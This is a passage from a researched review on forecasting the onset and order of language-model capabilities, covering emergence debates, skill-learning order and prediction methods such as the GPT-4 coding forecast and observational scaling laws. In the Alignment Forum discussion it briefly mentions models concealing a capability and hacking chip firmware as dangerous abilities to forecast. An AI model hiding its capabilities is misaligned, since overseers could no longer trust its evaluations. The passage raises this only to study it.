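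*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that researchers have developed several methods of predicting success on a task from smaller models since the 2022 paper, which many people had read as showing that emergence rules out forecasting.

### The challenge to name the perplexity

In 2022, before either of Schaeffer's papers, AI researchers argued about the same graphs on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda had written a post about seven BIG-bench tasks with sharp upturns. They pointed out that the log-likelihood of the correct answers rose smoothly on these tasks, and took this as evidence that researchers may be able to predict dangerous abilities before models have them.

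Gwern Branwen, an independent writer known for early essays on scaling, asked exactly which perplexity on the smooth graph corresponded to each jump on the jagged graph of task performance. He also asked why the two graphs did not instead show that one cannot predict the jumps from the loss.

Paul Christiano answered that the point at which success rises suddenly would depend on details of the test, such as what counts as success, how long the outputs are and how much the model's scores vary. If a model's preference for the right answer grows steadily, accuracy will rise quickly once the preference is large compared with the noise. Success on a task with many steps will rise quickly once each step is reliable enough. He conceded that nobody had shown that forecasters could estimate the point from such details, and proposed a blind test, which he expected them to pass.

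Branwen did not accept that scoring must be the cause when one measure improves smoothly and another jumps, because networks can also change abruptly inside in ways that the total loss hides. Christiano agreed that this can happen, but thought it an unlikely explanation for the BIG-bench jumps, because the researchers had measured log-likelihood and accuracy on the same questions.

Perez then narrowed his claim. He thought the direction of the trend could be used to predict whether a behaviour would eventually appear, rather than when. Branwen objected that the post showed smooth curves only for tasks on which performance had jumped. Perhaps the tasks on which it stayed flat had equally smooth curves, and nobody could tell which curve belonged to which task if they were shuffled. A smooth curve would then show only that the model was improving at something.

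This objection seems right about the evidence that Perez and Nanda presented. Wei and colleagues did not settle it either, since the six tasks whose loss they examined had all improved suddenly. The objection is also a serious problem for forecasting the order in which capabilities appear, because if every task shows smooth progress, a forecaster cannot use that alone to predict which task will cross its threshold first.

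But a loss curve has a level and a slope as well as a shape. If accuracy per token on a 30-token answer rises from 70 to 80 percent, the answer loss falls from 10.7 to 6.7 nats. That is a large drop, but exact-match success would still be only about 0.1 percent. On a second task, a fall in answer loss from 4 to 3 nats would look less impressive, yet the loss would be much closer to the 2.3 nats needed for a 10 percent success rate. Someone who knew both levels and both slopes could forecast reasonably well which task the model would succeed at first if the trends continued, so for simple tasks like these, Christiano's answer is better than Branwen acknowledged.

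The variation that Christiano mentioned makes the calculation harder. Suppose a model's average answer loss is 3 nats on each of two tasks. On the first, every question has a loss of 3 nats, so the model succeeds about 5 percent of the time. On the second, half of the questions have a loss of almost zero and half have a loss of 6 nats, so it succeeds about 50 percent of the time. Only the second task has passed a 10 percent threshold, and a forecaster would need the loss on individual questions to see the difference. On multiple-choice tests, the forecaster would also need the probabilities of the wrong choices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these can differ by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the correct choice. They thought that fitting a separate trend to every wrong choice might be possible, but left open whether such trends would extrapolate.

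The prompt also affects how scores change with model size. In Web of Lies, a BIG-bench task that Branwen mentioned, the model has to work out who is telling the truth. Wei and colleagues had listed it among the tasks on which no model beat chance. Other researchers then prompted PaLM to write out its reasoning before answering, and its score rose with model size from about 45 percent to nearly 100 percent. A forecaster who had looked only at results from the original prompt would have placed this task last, behind dozens that PaLM could already do.

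Many abilities that people worry about have no single correct answer whose likelihood researchers could track. One participant asked what the equivalent curve would be for concealing a capability or hacking a computer chip's firmware. Perez suggested asking models directly how they would behave and tracking the likelihood of the worrying answers. That might reveal a growing tendency, but it doesn't measure whether the model could carry out the hack. There are many ways to write a working attack, so a model may become more likely to write one without becoming more likely to reproduce any particular example.

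## Whether models learn skills in a regular order

Total loss is an average, so it can fall smoothly while a model learns one skill after another. To see the order, researchers have to test copies of a model saved at many points in training. Several groups have done this and found that models learn simple skills in a fairly regular order, even when their designs and training data differ. There is much less evidence of a regular order for hard skills, or for skills that a model learns at about the same time.

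### A smooth curve made of sudden steps

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that predicting text takes a vast number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help predict many more tokens than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.

The smooth power law follows in a few lines. Number the skills from the most used to the least used, and let p_k be the share of tokens for which the model needs skill k. Assume that p_k is proportional to 1/k^(α+1). With α = 0.4, for example, skill 10 comes up about 25 times less often than skill 1. Assume also that each token calls for only one skill, and that the loss on a token averages b before the model has learned that skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has a loss of

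L(n) = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ...)

The sum covers the skills the model still lacks. It is roughly the integral of 1/k^(α+1) from n to infinity, which is proportional to 1/n^α. The loss above the floor a is therefore a power law in the number of skills learned, n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss above the floor falls as 1/N^α. The size term in the Hoffmann formula has the same form.

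Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open models. With that value, a model with ten times the parameters would have ten times as many skills, but its loss above the floor would be only 17 percent lower.

The loss in this model depends on how many skills have been learned and how often each one helps, but not on what the skills are. Suppose skill 1,000 is adding two-digit numbers and skill 1,001 is forming Spanish plurals. Swapping the two labels wouldn't change the loss curve, so nobody could tell from the curve which skill comes first. The theory does imply an order, because a skill that helps twice as often takes half as many training steps to learn. To use that order, a forecaster would need to know how often each skill helps, which Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating from the training text. Estimating the frequency is easy for a single word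 but hard for something like deduction, which has no fixed form to search for.

They first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd number of ones. Subtask frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. The results were noisier when they varied network size instead of the amount of data, possibly because a network's random starting values influenced which subtasks it learned.

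The evidence from real text is weaker. When the researchers tracked tokens across Pythia models of increasing size, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most improved at several. They also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to draw on the same skill. The group sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, and the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2. The researchers said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they conceded that skills may depend on one another.

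The theory also fits training time poorly. It implies that loss falls more slowly with training steps than with parameters, with an exponent of α/(α+1) instead of α. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this usually underestimates the exponent for steps. It proposes a "domino" model, in which some skills start to improve only when others are complete, and which gives equal exponents for steps and parameters. The corrected Hoffmann constants, 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for tokens, fit the domino model better, since the quantization model would predict a token exponent of 0.258 from a parameter exponent of 0.348. The paper does not claim that the domino model fully describes scaling. The choice of model matters for predicting order because a skill's timing depends only on its own frequency in the quantization model, while in the domino model a delay to one skill also delays the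 skills that depend on it.

### Breakthroughs beneath the average

Occasionally one skill matters for so many tokens that learning it visibly lowers the total loss. Early in training, for example, models form induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, they make "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". The total loss drops noticeably as they form. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Catherine Olsson and others that found they form after about 2.5 billion tokens of training.

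Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that such breakthroughs happen throughout training and that averaging the loss conceals most of them. They trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, and recorded its loss on 5,000 digits of the answers every 20 steps. The model improved at different times on digits in different positions, so grouping the digits by their loss curves largely separated the positions. The grouping did not isolate carrying, since only about half of the digits involved a carry even in the group with the most carries.

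They then divided each change in loss among 50 directions in which the parameters could move, and grouped digits whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction. In one of the new groups, 97 percent of the digits involved a carry. None of the groups based on undivided loss had a breakthrough after the total loss had levelled off. About 36 percent of the new groups did, so the model was still learning distinct things while its loss curve looked flat.

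The same method found groups in a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers labeled these groups by hand after looking at them, so it is less certain that each group is a real skill. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and they used it only on these two small models. It seems plausible that larger models learn the same way, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

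### Frequency and difficulty

The clearest evidence that models learn common things first comes from word frequency. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models of different designs and tested each about 200 times during training on 611 words from a list psychologists use to track children's vocabulary. They counted a word as learned when the model's average error on it had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. Frequency alone explained 91 to 94 percent of the variation in when the models learned the words, compared with about 1 percent in children.

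Children learn words for concrete things earlier, but concreteness had no significant effect on when the models learned a word. The models also learned longer words earlier, whereas children learn them later. Chang and Bergen guess that the models learned short words later because short words tend to have more meanings. A forecaster who relies on what people find easy could therefore get the order wrong even for single words.

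Models of different designs also pass through the same broad phases. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, the standard design, and the rest used two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. They compared each checkpoint's predictions with how often words and word sequences appeared in its training text. In every model, the predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then those of two-word sequences, then those of longer sequences, up to five words. Among models of the three designs that trained on the same text in the same order, predictions correlated at .93 or more at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards.

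This is strong evidence that a model's design matters little for what it learns early. The order is also partly expected, because any particular five-word sequence is far rarer than the words in it, so a model needs more text to learn its statistics. The order gives little evidence about when a model will learn to do algebra.

Frequency cannot fully explain the order in which models learn skills. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained models of six sizes on eight small tasks that came up equally often, so frequency alone gives no reason to expect a model to learn one before another. For six of the tasks at medium difficulty, the table gives the training step at which each model first got at least half of the answers right and kept doing so for three checkpoints.

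| Task | 0.4M parameters | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 700 | 700 | 400 | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Sorting | 1,100 | 900 | 900 | 700 | 900 | 500 |
| Parity | 900 | 900 | 3,700 | 2,500 | 600 | 900 |
| Addition | 5,700 | 3,100 | 3,900 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 2,600 |
| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 5,100 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
| Multiplication | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 |

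Multiplication took roughly seven to twelve times as long to learn as copying, so some tasks are harder for these models. Models of every size learned the three arithmetic tasks after the other three. A forecaster who had seen only the smallest model could have predicted this for all the others, but would have done no better than chance at predicting whether modular arithmetic comes before multiplication, because that order switches back and forth as the models grow. Models learned parity (deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones) anywhere from just after copying to just before addition.

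Billa also looked inside the models for early signs of new capabilities. One measure estimates how many dimensions a model effectively uses to represent a task. It fell sharply early in training and then recovered, and on hard tasks the low point always came before the model could do the task. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the low point on a logical deduction task came about 49,000 steps before the model reached the threshold. A simple classifier could also extract the right answer from the model's internal state before the model itself produced it.

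This is a weaker warning of a particular skill than it sounds, because in the small models the measure collapsed within the first 1,000 steps for every task. The collapse was therefore bound to precede any skill that took several thousand steps to learn. For the same reason, we can infer little from it about the order in which skills appear, and Billa accepts that it does not show when a capability will arrive relative to others.

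Skills can also depend on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several competing accounts of how they do. In some, a model has to learn the parts of a skill before the whole, and in others, broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Testing these accounts requires a set of tasks whose parts are known in advance.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

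Liu and colleagues built such a set. It has 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Another 38 tasks chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards. They ran all 91 tasks on about 20 checkpoints of each model, from at most the first trillion tokens of its training, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one.

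The models have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and come from four families, with different developers and training text. Liu and colleagues write that they tracked nine models, but their table of correlations lists ten, which is consistent with the 45 pairs they report.

With a threshold of 80 percent, the rank correlation between two models' orders (1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) ranged from .64 to .93 and averaged .81. Two models with a correlation of .81 put roughly four out of five pairs of tasks in the same order. Models learned copying and easy pronouns first, then changing between upper and lower case, word forms such as plurals, translation, and finally a range of harder and composite tasks. Two models from the same developer, one trained largely on code and the other on ordinary prose, had a correlation of .87, which is some of the best evidence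 so far that the order doesn't just reflect one dataset.

Composite tasks mostly came after their parts. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite appeared after both parts or at the same time as the later one. In 19 it came before one part, and in 3 it came before both. If the onsets of a composite and its two parts fell in random order, each of these outcomes would occur about 25 times, so the pattern is clearly not due to chance, though it has many exceptions.

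All three complete reversals involved giving a first letter, and the design of the tests may explain them. The simple task is to give the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites require the first letter of a single word, so the simple task could easily be harder for a model than the composites that supposedly include it.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a composite task's entire learning curve without using its scores. They took the average internal state of a model while it did the task correctly, and found other tasks with similar internal states. They then combined those tasks' learning curves, weighting the most similar tasks most heavily. For 26 composite tasks, the predicted curves matched the real ones with an average R² of about .68 to .84, depending on the model. One model's R² was .99 for translating from French and capitalising the result, but .51 for the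 same task in the other direction.

This regularity is striking, but it is not yet a forecast. The internal states come from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the researchers could apply the method only to tasks that some version of the model could already do. The method also uses the other tasks' actual scores at each point in training. And R² here measures whether two curves have the same shape, so a prediction can score well while being too high or too low throughout. When the researchers used only simple tasks to predict the largest model's curves, R² rose from .84 to .86, but the average error in accuracy rose from 10 to 24 percentage points, which could easily put a task on the wrong side of a threshold.

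### How much the agreement means

The correlation depends heavily on the choice of threshold. With fixed thresholds of 50 and 80 percent, Liu and colleagues found average correlations of .86 and .79. They repeated the analysis on 36 pairs of models with relative thresholds, which set a task's onset at the point where the model reaches some fraction of its own best score. The average correlation fell to .53 at half of the best score and .50 at four fifths. For one pair it was only .08.

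Their explanation is that a relative threshold means little when a model never learns the task. If its best score is 10 percent, it reaches half of that at 5 percent, possibly by luck. Chang and Bergen's word study supports this explanation. It also used a relative threshold, and word frequency still predicted the learning order very well in all four models, perhaps because every model got reasonably good at every word.

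But fixed thresholds may also make the agreement look better than it is. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never learned together at the end of its order. If two models fail the same hard tasks, their orders therefore match on those tasks, even though there is no evidence of the order in which either model would learn them. Twelve of the 38 composite tasks require a reversed word, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. These tasks may also count in favour of the rule that composites are learned after their parts, since a composite that is never learned cannot break the rule. It would help to see the correlation for only the tasks that both models eventually pass.

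The tests are also coarse. Some tasks have only 5 or 10 questions. On a test with 10 questions, a model with a true success rate of 70 percent will score 80 percent or more about 38 percent of the time, so it could seem to pass well before it should. This probably doesn't invalidate the average of .79, because that figure comes from a version in which a model had to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row. The gaps of about 20 billion tokens between checkpoints are harder to correct for. Researchers cited by van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models form several kinds of internal mechanism, including induction heads, between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training. Skills that depend on these mechanisms could appear one after another before the second checkpoint and look simultaneous.

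Forecasters normally have the small model first, so the correlation between small and large models matters more to them than the average correlation. These correlations are lower than the average. In the OLMo-2 family, the correlation was .72 between the smallest and largest models, with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, and .93 between the two larger ones. The lowest correlation in the study, .64, was between its smallest and largest models. The largest is about 30 times the size of the smallest, but the two also differ in training data and age, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement is due to size.

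### Other seeds and other data

Two training runs can differ even when the developer changes nothing on purpose, because a number called the seed determines each run's random starting parameters and the random order of its training text. If the order in which models learn skills varied a lot from seed to seed, nobody could forecast it from other models, however good the theory.

van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, which with the original runs makes fifty. The runs were very alike. Accuracy began to rise after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, whatever the seed or size. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states found that information about grammar and meaning built up along similar paths too. Only two runs, both of the largest size, ended with accuracy far from that of their siblings,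 and both had suffered sudden spikes in loss during training.

Individual answers were much less stable. Agreement between runs peaked at about 0.7 early on, then settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means two models give identical answers and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. Two runs can therefore reach the same score on a science test while getting different questions right. A forecast that models will learn one broad task before another has a reasonable chance of holding for any seed, but a forecast about the order of two particular questions may fail for reasons no one could have known in advance.

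The study of fifty runs didn't include an experiment like the one with 91 tasks. Liu and colleagues had only one run of each model, so we can't tell whether a correlation of .81 between different models is well below the correlation between two seeds of the same model or close to it. The small models in the seed study would be of limited help in finding out, because they did no better than chance on several of the harder tests.

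Changing the order of the training text seems to affect how fast models learn more than the sequence in which they learn. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of three measures: how common the words are, how early people learn them, or how varied the verbs are. They fitted a statistical model to the training runs to divide them into phases. The runs went through the same sequence of phases regardless of how the text was ordered, but spent different amounts of time in each.

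However, the phases come from 14 statistics of the models' parameters, not from tests of what the models could do. Two skills could change places within a phase, or even between phases, without affecting the result. Sorting also moved whole sources of text. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more computer code near the beginning, which probably affected when a model learned to program.

Training a model on other data before ordinary text can considerably change when it gains skills. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, then on about 100 billion tokens of English. They tested it on 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues. It reached an average accuracy of 80 percent after 36 billion fewer tokens of English than a model trained without the logic. Its final accuracy was 87.4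 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the other model.

The two models' final perplexities were 11.07 and 11.18, a difference in loss of 0.01 nats. A third model, which had started with strings of nested brackets, also finished at 11.07 but scored only 80.3 percent on the tasks. Judged by loss alone, the logic and the brackets would have seemed to work equally well.

The gains from logic were largest in word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks. If models learn some skills earlier but others less so, the order of some pairs of skills could change, but Cheng and colleagues report average accuracies, not the order in which skills appeared. They also had only one full run of each kind, and included a task only if at least one of their models reached 80 percent on it.

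### From training runs to the frontier

All of this evidence is about order within training runs, and most of it comes from models that are tiny by current standards. The largest model in the 91-task experiment has 13 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues chose tasks that a 1-billion-parameter model could plausibly learn. Frontier models passed nearly all of these tasks years ago. The capabilities people now want to put in order, such as finding new mathematical proofs or running a company's accounts, involve longer tasks that are rarer in training text, and developers target them after pretraining.

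Frequency in the training text will probably become less useful for predicting when models gain skills that developers teach by other means, but dependence between skills should remain useful. Whatever its size or training, a model can't do a task reliably unless it can do the steps that the task requires. For instance, finding a security flaw is a step in many attacks on computer networks and also in repairing them, so we can expect models to find flaws before they do either job well. We can't predict from this whether models will learn attack or repair first, because neither is a step in the other.

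## Predicting a capability's onset from smaller models

Developers usually train a series of small models before they train a large one. Since 2023, several groups have used small models to forecast how well a larger model will do a particular task, or when models will first be able to do it. These methods predict one task at a time, so to forecast the order in which models will learn several tasks, a forecaster has to apply a method to each one and compare the results. That works only if the prediction errors are smaller than the gaps between the tasks' onsets.

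### The GPT-4 coding forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Besides the model's loss, OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It started from models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, measured how often each model solved each problem, and fitted a power law:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α / C^k

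The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. The main miss was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

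Few developers have registered a forecast of ability across such a large gap in compute. But the formula works only for problems that every model in the series solves at least once, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore could not use it to predict the onset of abilities that the small models lacked entirely, which is what people most want to predict.

The formula also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the average pass rate. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent. Its average pass rate is 45.5 percent, but its average logarithm is the same as if it solved both in 9.5 percent of attempts. Sorting the problems by difficulty reduces this discrepancy but does not remove it.

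The same report contains a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when the outcome went against those odds. Among OpenAI's smaller models, performance fell as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the trend would have placed this ability last in the order, or predicted that it would never appear.

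### Measuring very small success rates

If a small model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary test will almost certainly give it a score of zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a method called PassUntil, which samples answers until one or two are correct. The estimated success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts. They usually set a limit of 100,000 attempts.

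To extrapolate, they assumed that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power law with model size N, at the same rate for every token. The chance of a correct answer is then

success rate = exp(−c / N^α)

Two measurements are enough to determine c and α. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with a billion succeeds once in 50. The loss on the whole answer has fallen by about two-thirds, from 11.5 to 3.9 nats. If it keeps falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in size, models will reach a 10 percent success rate at about 3.1 billion parameters and 50 percent at about 40 billion. A forecaster could do the same for a second task and compare the sizes at which models reach a given success rate on each.

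Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. They trained two such series, on different mixtures of text and code. They made the predictions below by fitting a separate curve to each question, and made some use of the loss on the correct answers.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
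| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Guessing a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first result is very close, but probably partly by luck, since the prediction for the emoji task was 19 percent too high. The extrapolation was also short. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute. It still failed at each of these tasks more than nine times out of ten, so the experiment tested predictions of the curve well before it reached any useful threshold.

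The formula did not fit at least five of eight tasks that required following an unusual pattern in the prompt. Success on these tasks accelerated relative to the formula. Hu and colleagues could fit a more complicated curve to these results afterwards but did not claim to predict them. They also proved that if each step of a multi-step task follows the formula, success on the whole task slows relative to the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits success. The simple formula would therefore put the onset of an accelerating task too late and that of a multi-step task too early, which could reverse their predicted order.

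The method also works less well when a model can guess the answer. With 100,000 attempts, a model may produce a short answer by chance, so the researchers removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It". On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement.

### Placing public models on a common scale

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 public models from 21 families rather than training their own. They collected the models' scores on eight standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills, then looked for a few underlying quantities that would account for most of the differences between the scores.

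Three scales were enough to explain about 97 percent of the variation in test scores. The first, which is roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80 percent by itself. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Within a family, a model's position on the first scale rises steadily with the logarithm of its training compute. Families differ in how much compute they need to reach a given position.

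To predict success on a new task, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the weaker models, relating their success to their positions on the three scales, and tested it on the stronger models. On four BIG-bench tasks from the list of emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues, including word unscrambling and three-digit subtraction, the curves were much better than compute at predicting where scores would rise. The researchers also used weaker models' scores to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

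Ruan and colleagues registered their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. One was Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 450 times as much compute as the largest model used to fit most of the curves. They report that the predictions held up.

This is good evidence that abilities rise together in a regular way, but the researchers needed Llama 3.1's scores on the standard tests to predict how well it would unscramble words. Nobody has those scores until the model exists. Predicting before training would also require an estimate of how efficiently the new model family turns compute into ability.

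The conditional forecast may be useful for predicting order. If only the first scale mattered, models would pass each task at a fixed point on it, so every family would pass the tasks in the same order. The other two scales allow the order to differ between families. A family trained mainly on code might pass a programming task before a reading task, while another might do the reverse. Ruan and colleagues judged each task's curve separately, so their results don't show how often such reversals occur.

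### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Another approach predicts capabilities from pretraining loss instead of model size. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve tasks. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores on these tasks, whether they were small and thoroughly trained or large and partly trained.

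On eight of the tasks, such as reading comprehension and trivia, scores improved as the loss fell, starting from the highest loss measured. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart to MMLU (C-Eval), a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them.

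This is the closest thing so far to a table of requirements like the one for spaceflight, but it has only two rows. It puts each of the eight easier tasks before each of the four harder ones, which orders 32 of the 66 possible pairs. It doesn't order the four harder tasks, which share a threshold, or the eight easier ones, which had already begun to improve. Comparing the losses at which models reach, say, 50 percent might order more of the pairs.

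The researchers also found the threshold by looking at models that had already crossed it, and nothing in the earlier scores indicated where it would be. OpenAI's figures have the same weakness, because they describe past models. According to The Rupture Brief, the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems once their loss had fallen to about 0.76.

A threshold of 2.2 also applies only to models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer and a similar design. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but later training can reverse a ranking by loss. In his figures, tabulated in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149).

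### Bringing the onset forward by fine-tuning

Prediction is hardest when every existing model is still guessing on the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got some information from such models by fine-tuning them, which means continuing to train them on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher loss than an ordinary one, and the more examples it gets, the higher the loss at which it starts.

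The researchers described each task by a line with a bend in it:

score = B + A × max(T − L, 0)

While the loss L is above T, the score stays at B, the level of guessing. Below T it rises in a straight line. T is therefore the onset, here meaning the point where a model first does better than chance. To see how T moves, they fine-tuned copies of weak models on different numbers of examples, n, and fitted

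T(n) = k × (ln n)^a + c

They then set n to the small number of examples in an ordinary test prompt. This predicts the loss at which models will begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models. They fitted the curves to 3-billion-parameter versions, nearly all of which performed at chance, and compared the forecasts with the actual onsets in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the actual onset. They then repeated the fits with weaker and weaker models to see how early a forecast could succeed.

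| Task | Error with all the 3-billion-parameter data (nats) | Furthest successful forecast (multiple of compute) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 0.064 | 2.3 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 0.003 | 1.9 |

This is progress, because extrapolating scores that are all at chance level would have predicted nothing. But 0.1 nats is a wide tolerance. The corrected Hoffmann formula, which describes different text, gives a model with 13 billion parameters a loss about 0.1 nats lower than one with 3 billion trained on the same number of tokens. An error that large could easily put two tasks in the wrong order.

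The forecasts were also fragile. Leaving out the two smallest sets of fine-tuning examples raised the error on the grammar task from 0.064 to 0.634 nats. Using only the last five checkpoints raised the error on the common-sense task from 0.003 to 1.165. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though another, based on weaker models, had succeeded.

Snell and colleagues did predict one order correctly. From small models, they predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, would start to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, and it did. This kind of prediction is useful for choosing training data, but it gives the order of two model series on one task rather than the order of two tasks.

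They also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16 percent of its problems. The researchers predicted that a larger model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this at the time, because it would take a LLaMA 2 model several times larger than any that Meta released.

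### How far the forecasts reached

| Method | What it predicts | Longest extrapolation tested | Was the forecast registered before the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 coding forecast | Pass rates on groups of problems | 1,000 times the compute | Yes |
| Repeated sampling | Success rate on one task | 2.6 times the compute | No, researchers held back the largest model |
| Observational scaling laws | Score on one task, given scores on others | About 450 times the compute | Yes, for the 20 newer models |
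| Loss thresholds | Loss at which one task leaves chance level | None | No |
| Fine-tuning | Loss at which one task leaves chance level | 4.3 times the compute | No, except for the unchecked APPS forecast |

None of these experiments tested a forecast of the order in which models would learn several tasks. The long extrapolations also used more information, since OpenAI used problems that small models could already solve, and Ruan and colleagues used the new models' scores on other tests. When every available model was still guessing, the furthest successful forecast reached only about four times the compute.

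### Tasks that do not follow the curve

All of these methods assume that performance on a task follows some simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested how often this is true on 46 tasks from an earlier study, in which Samir Gadre and others had reported that models' average performance could be predicted from their loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear trend, or had no trend.

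Forecasting the order of two tasks requires both to be predictable. The 46 tasks form 1,035 pairs, but only 153 of these, or 15 percent, have both tasks in the predictable group.

The details of an experiment can also change the result. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in Gadre's experiments but improved smoothly in another group's, which differed in model design and the number of answer choices, among other things. On a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than those trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but slower when they measured it on computer code.

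The 39 percent figure counts tasks that fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, which is not the same as the share of abilities that can be predicted. A task with a regular S-shaped curve can fail to fit. Some tasks without a trend may have been too hard for the models tested. One test looked trendless in the second group's results only because that group's models covered a narrow range of losses. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. Even so, a forecaster should check that a task has a stable trend before extending it.

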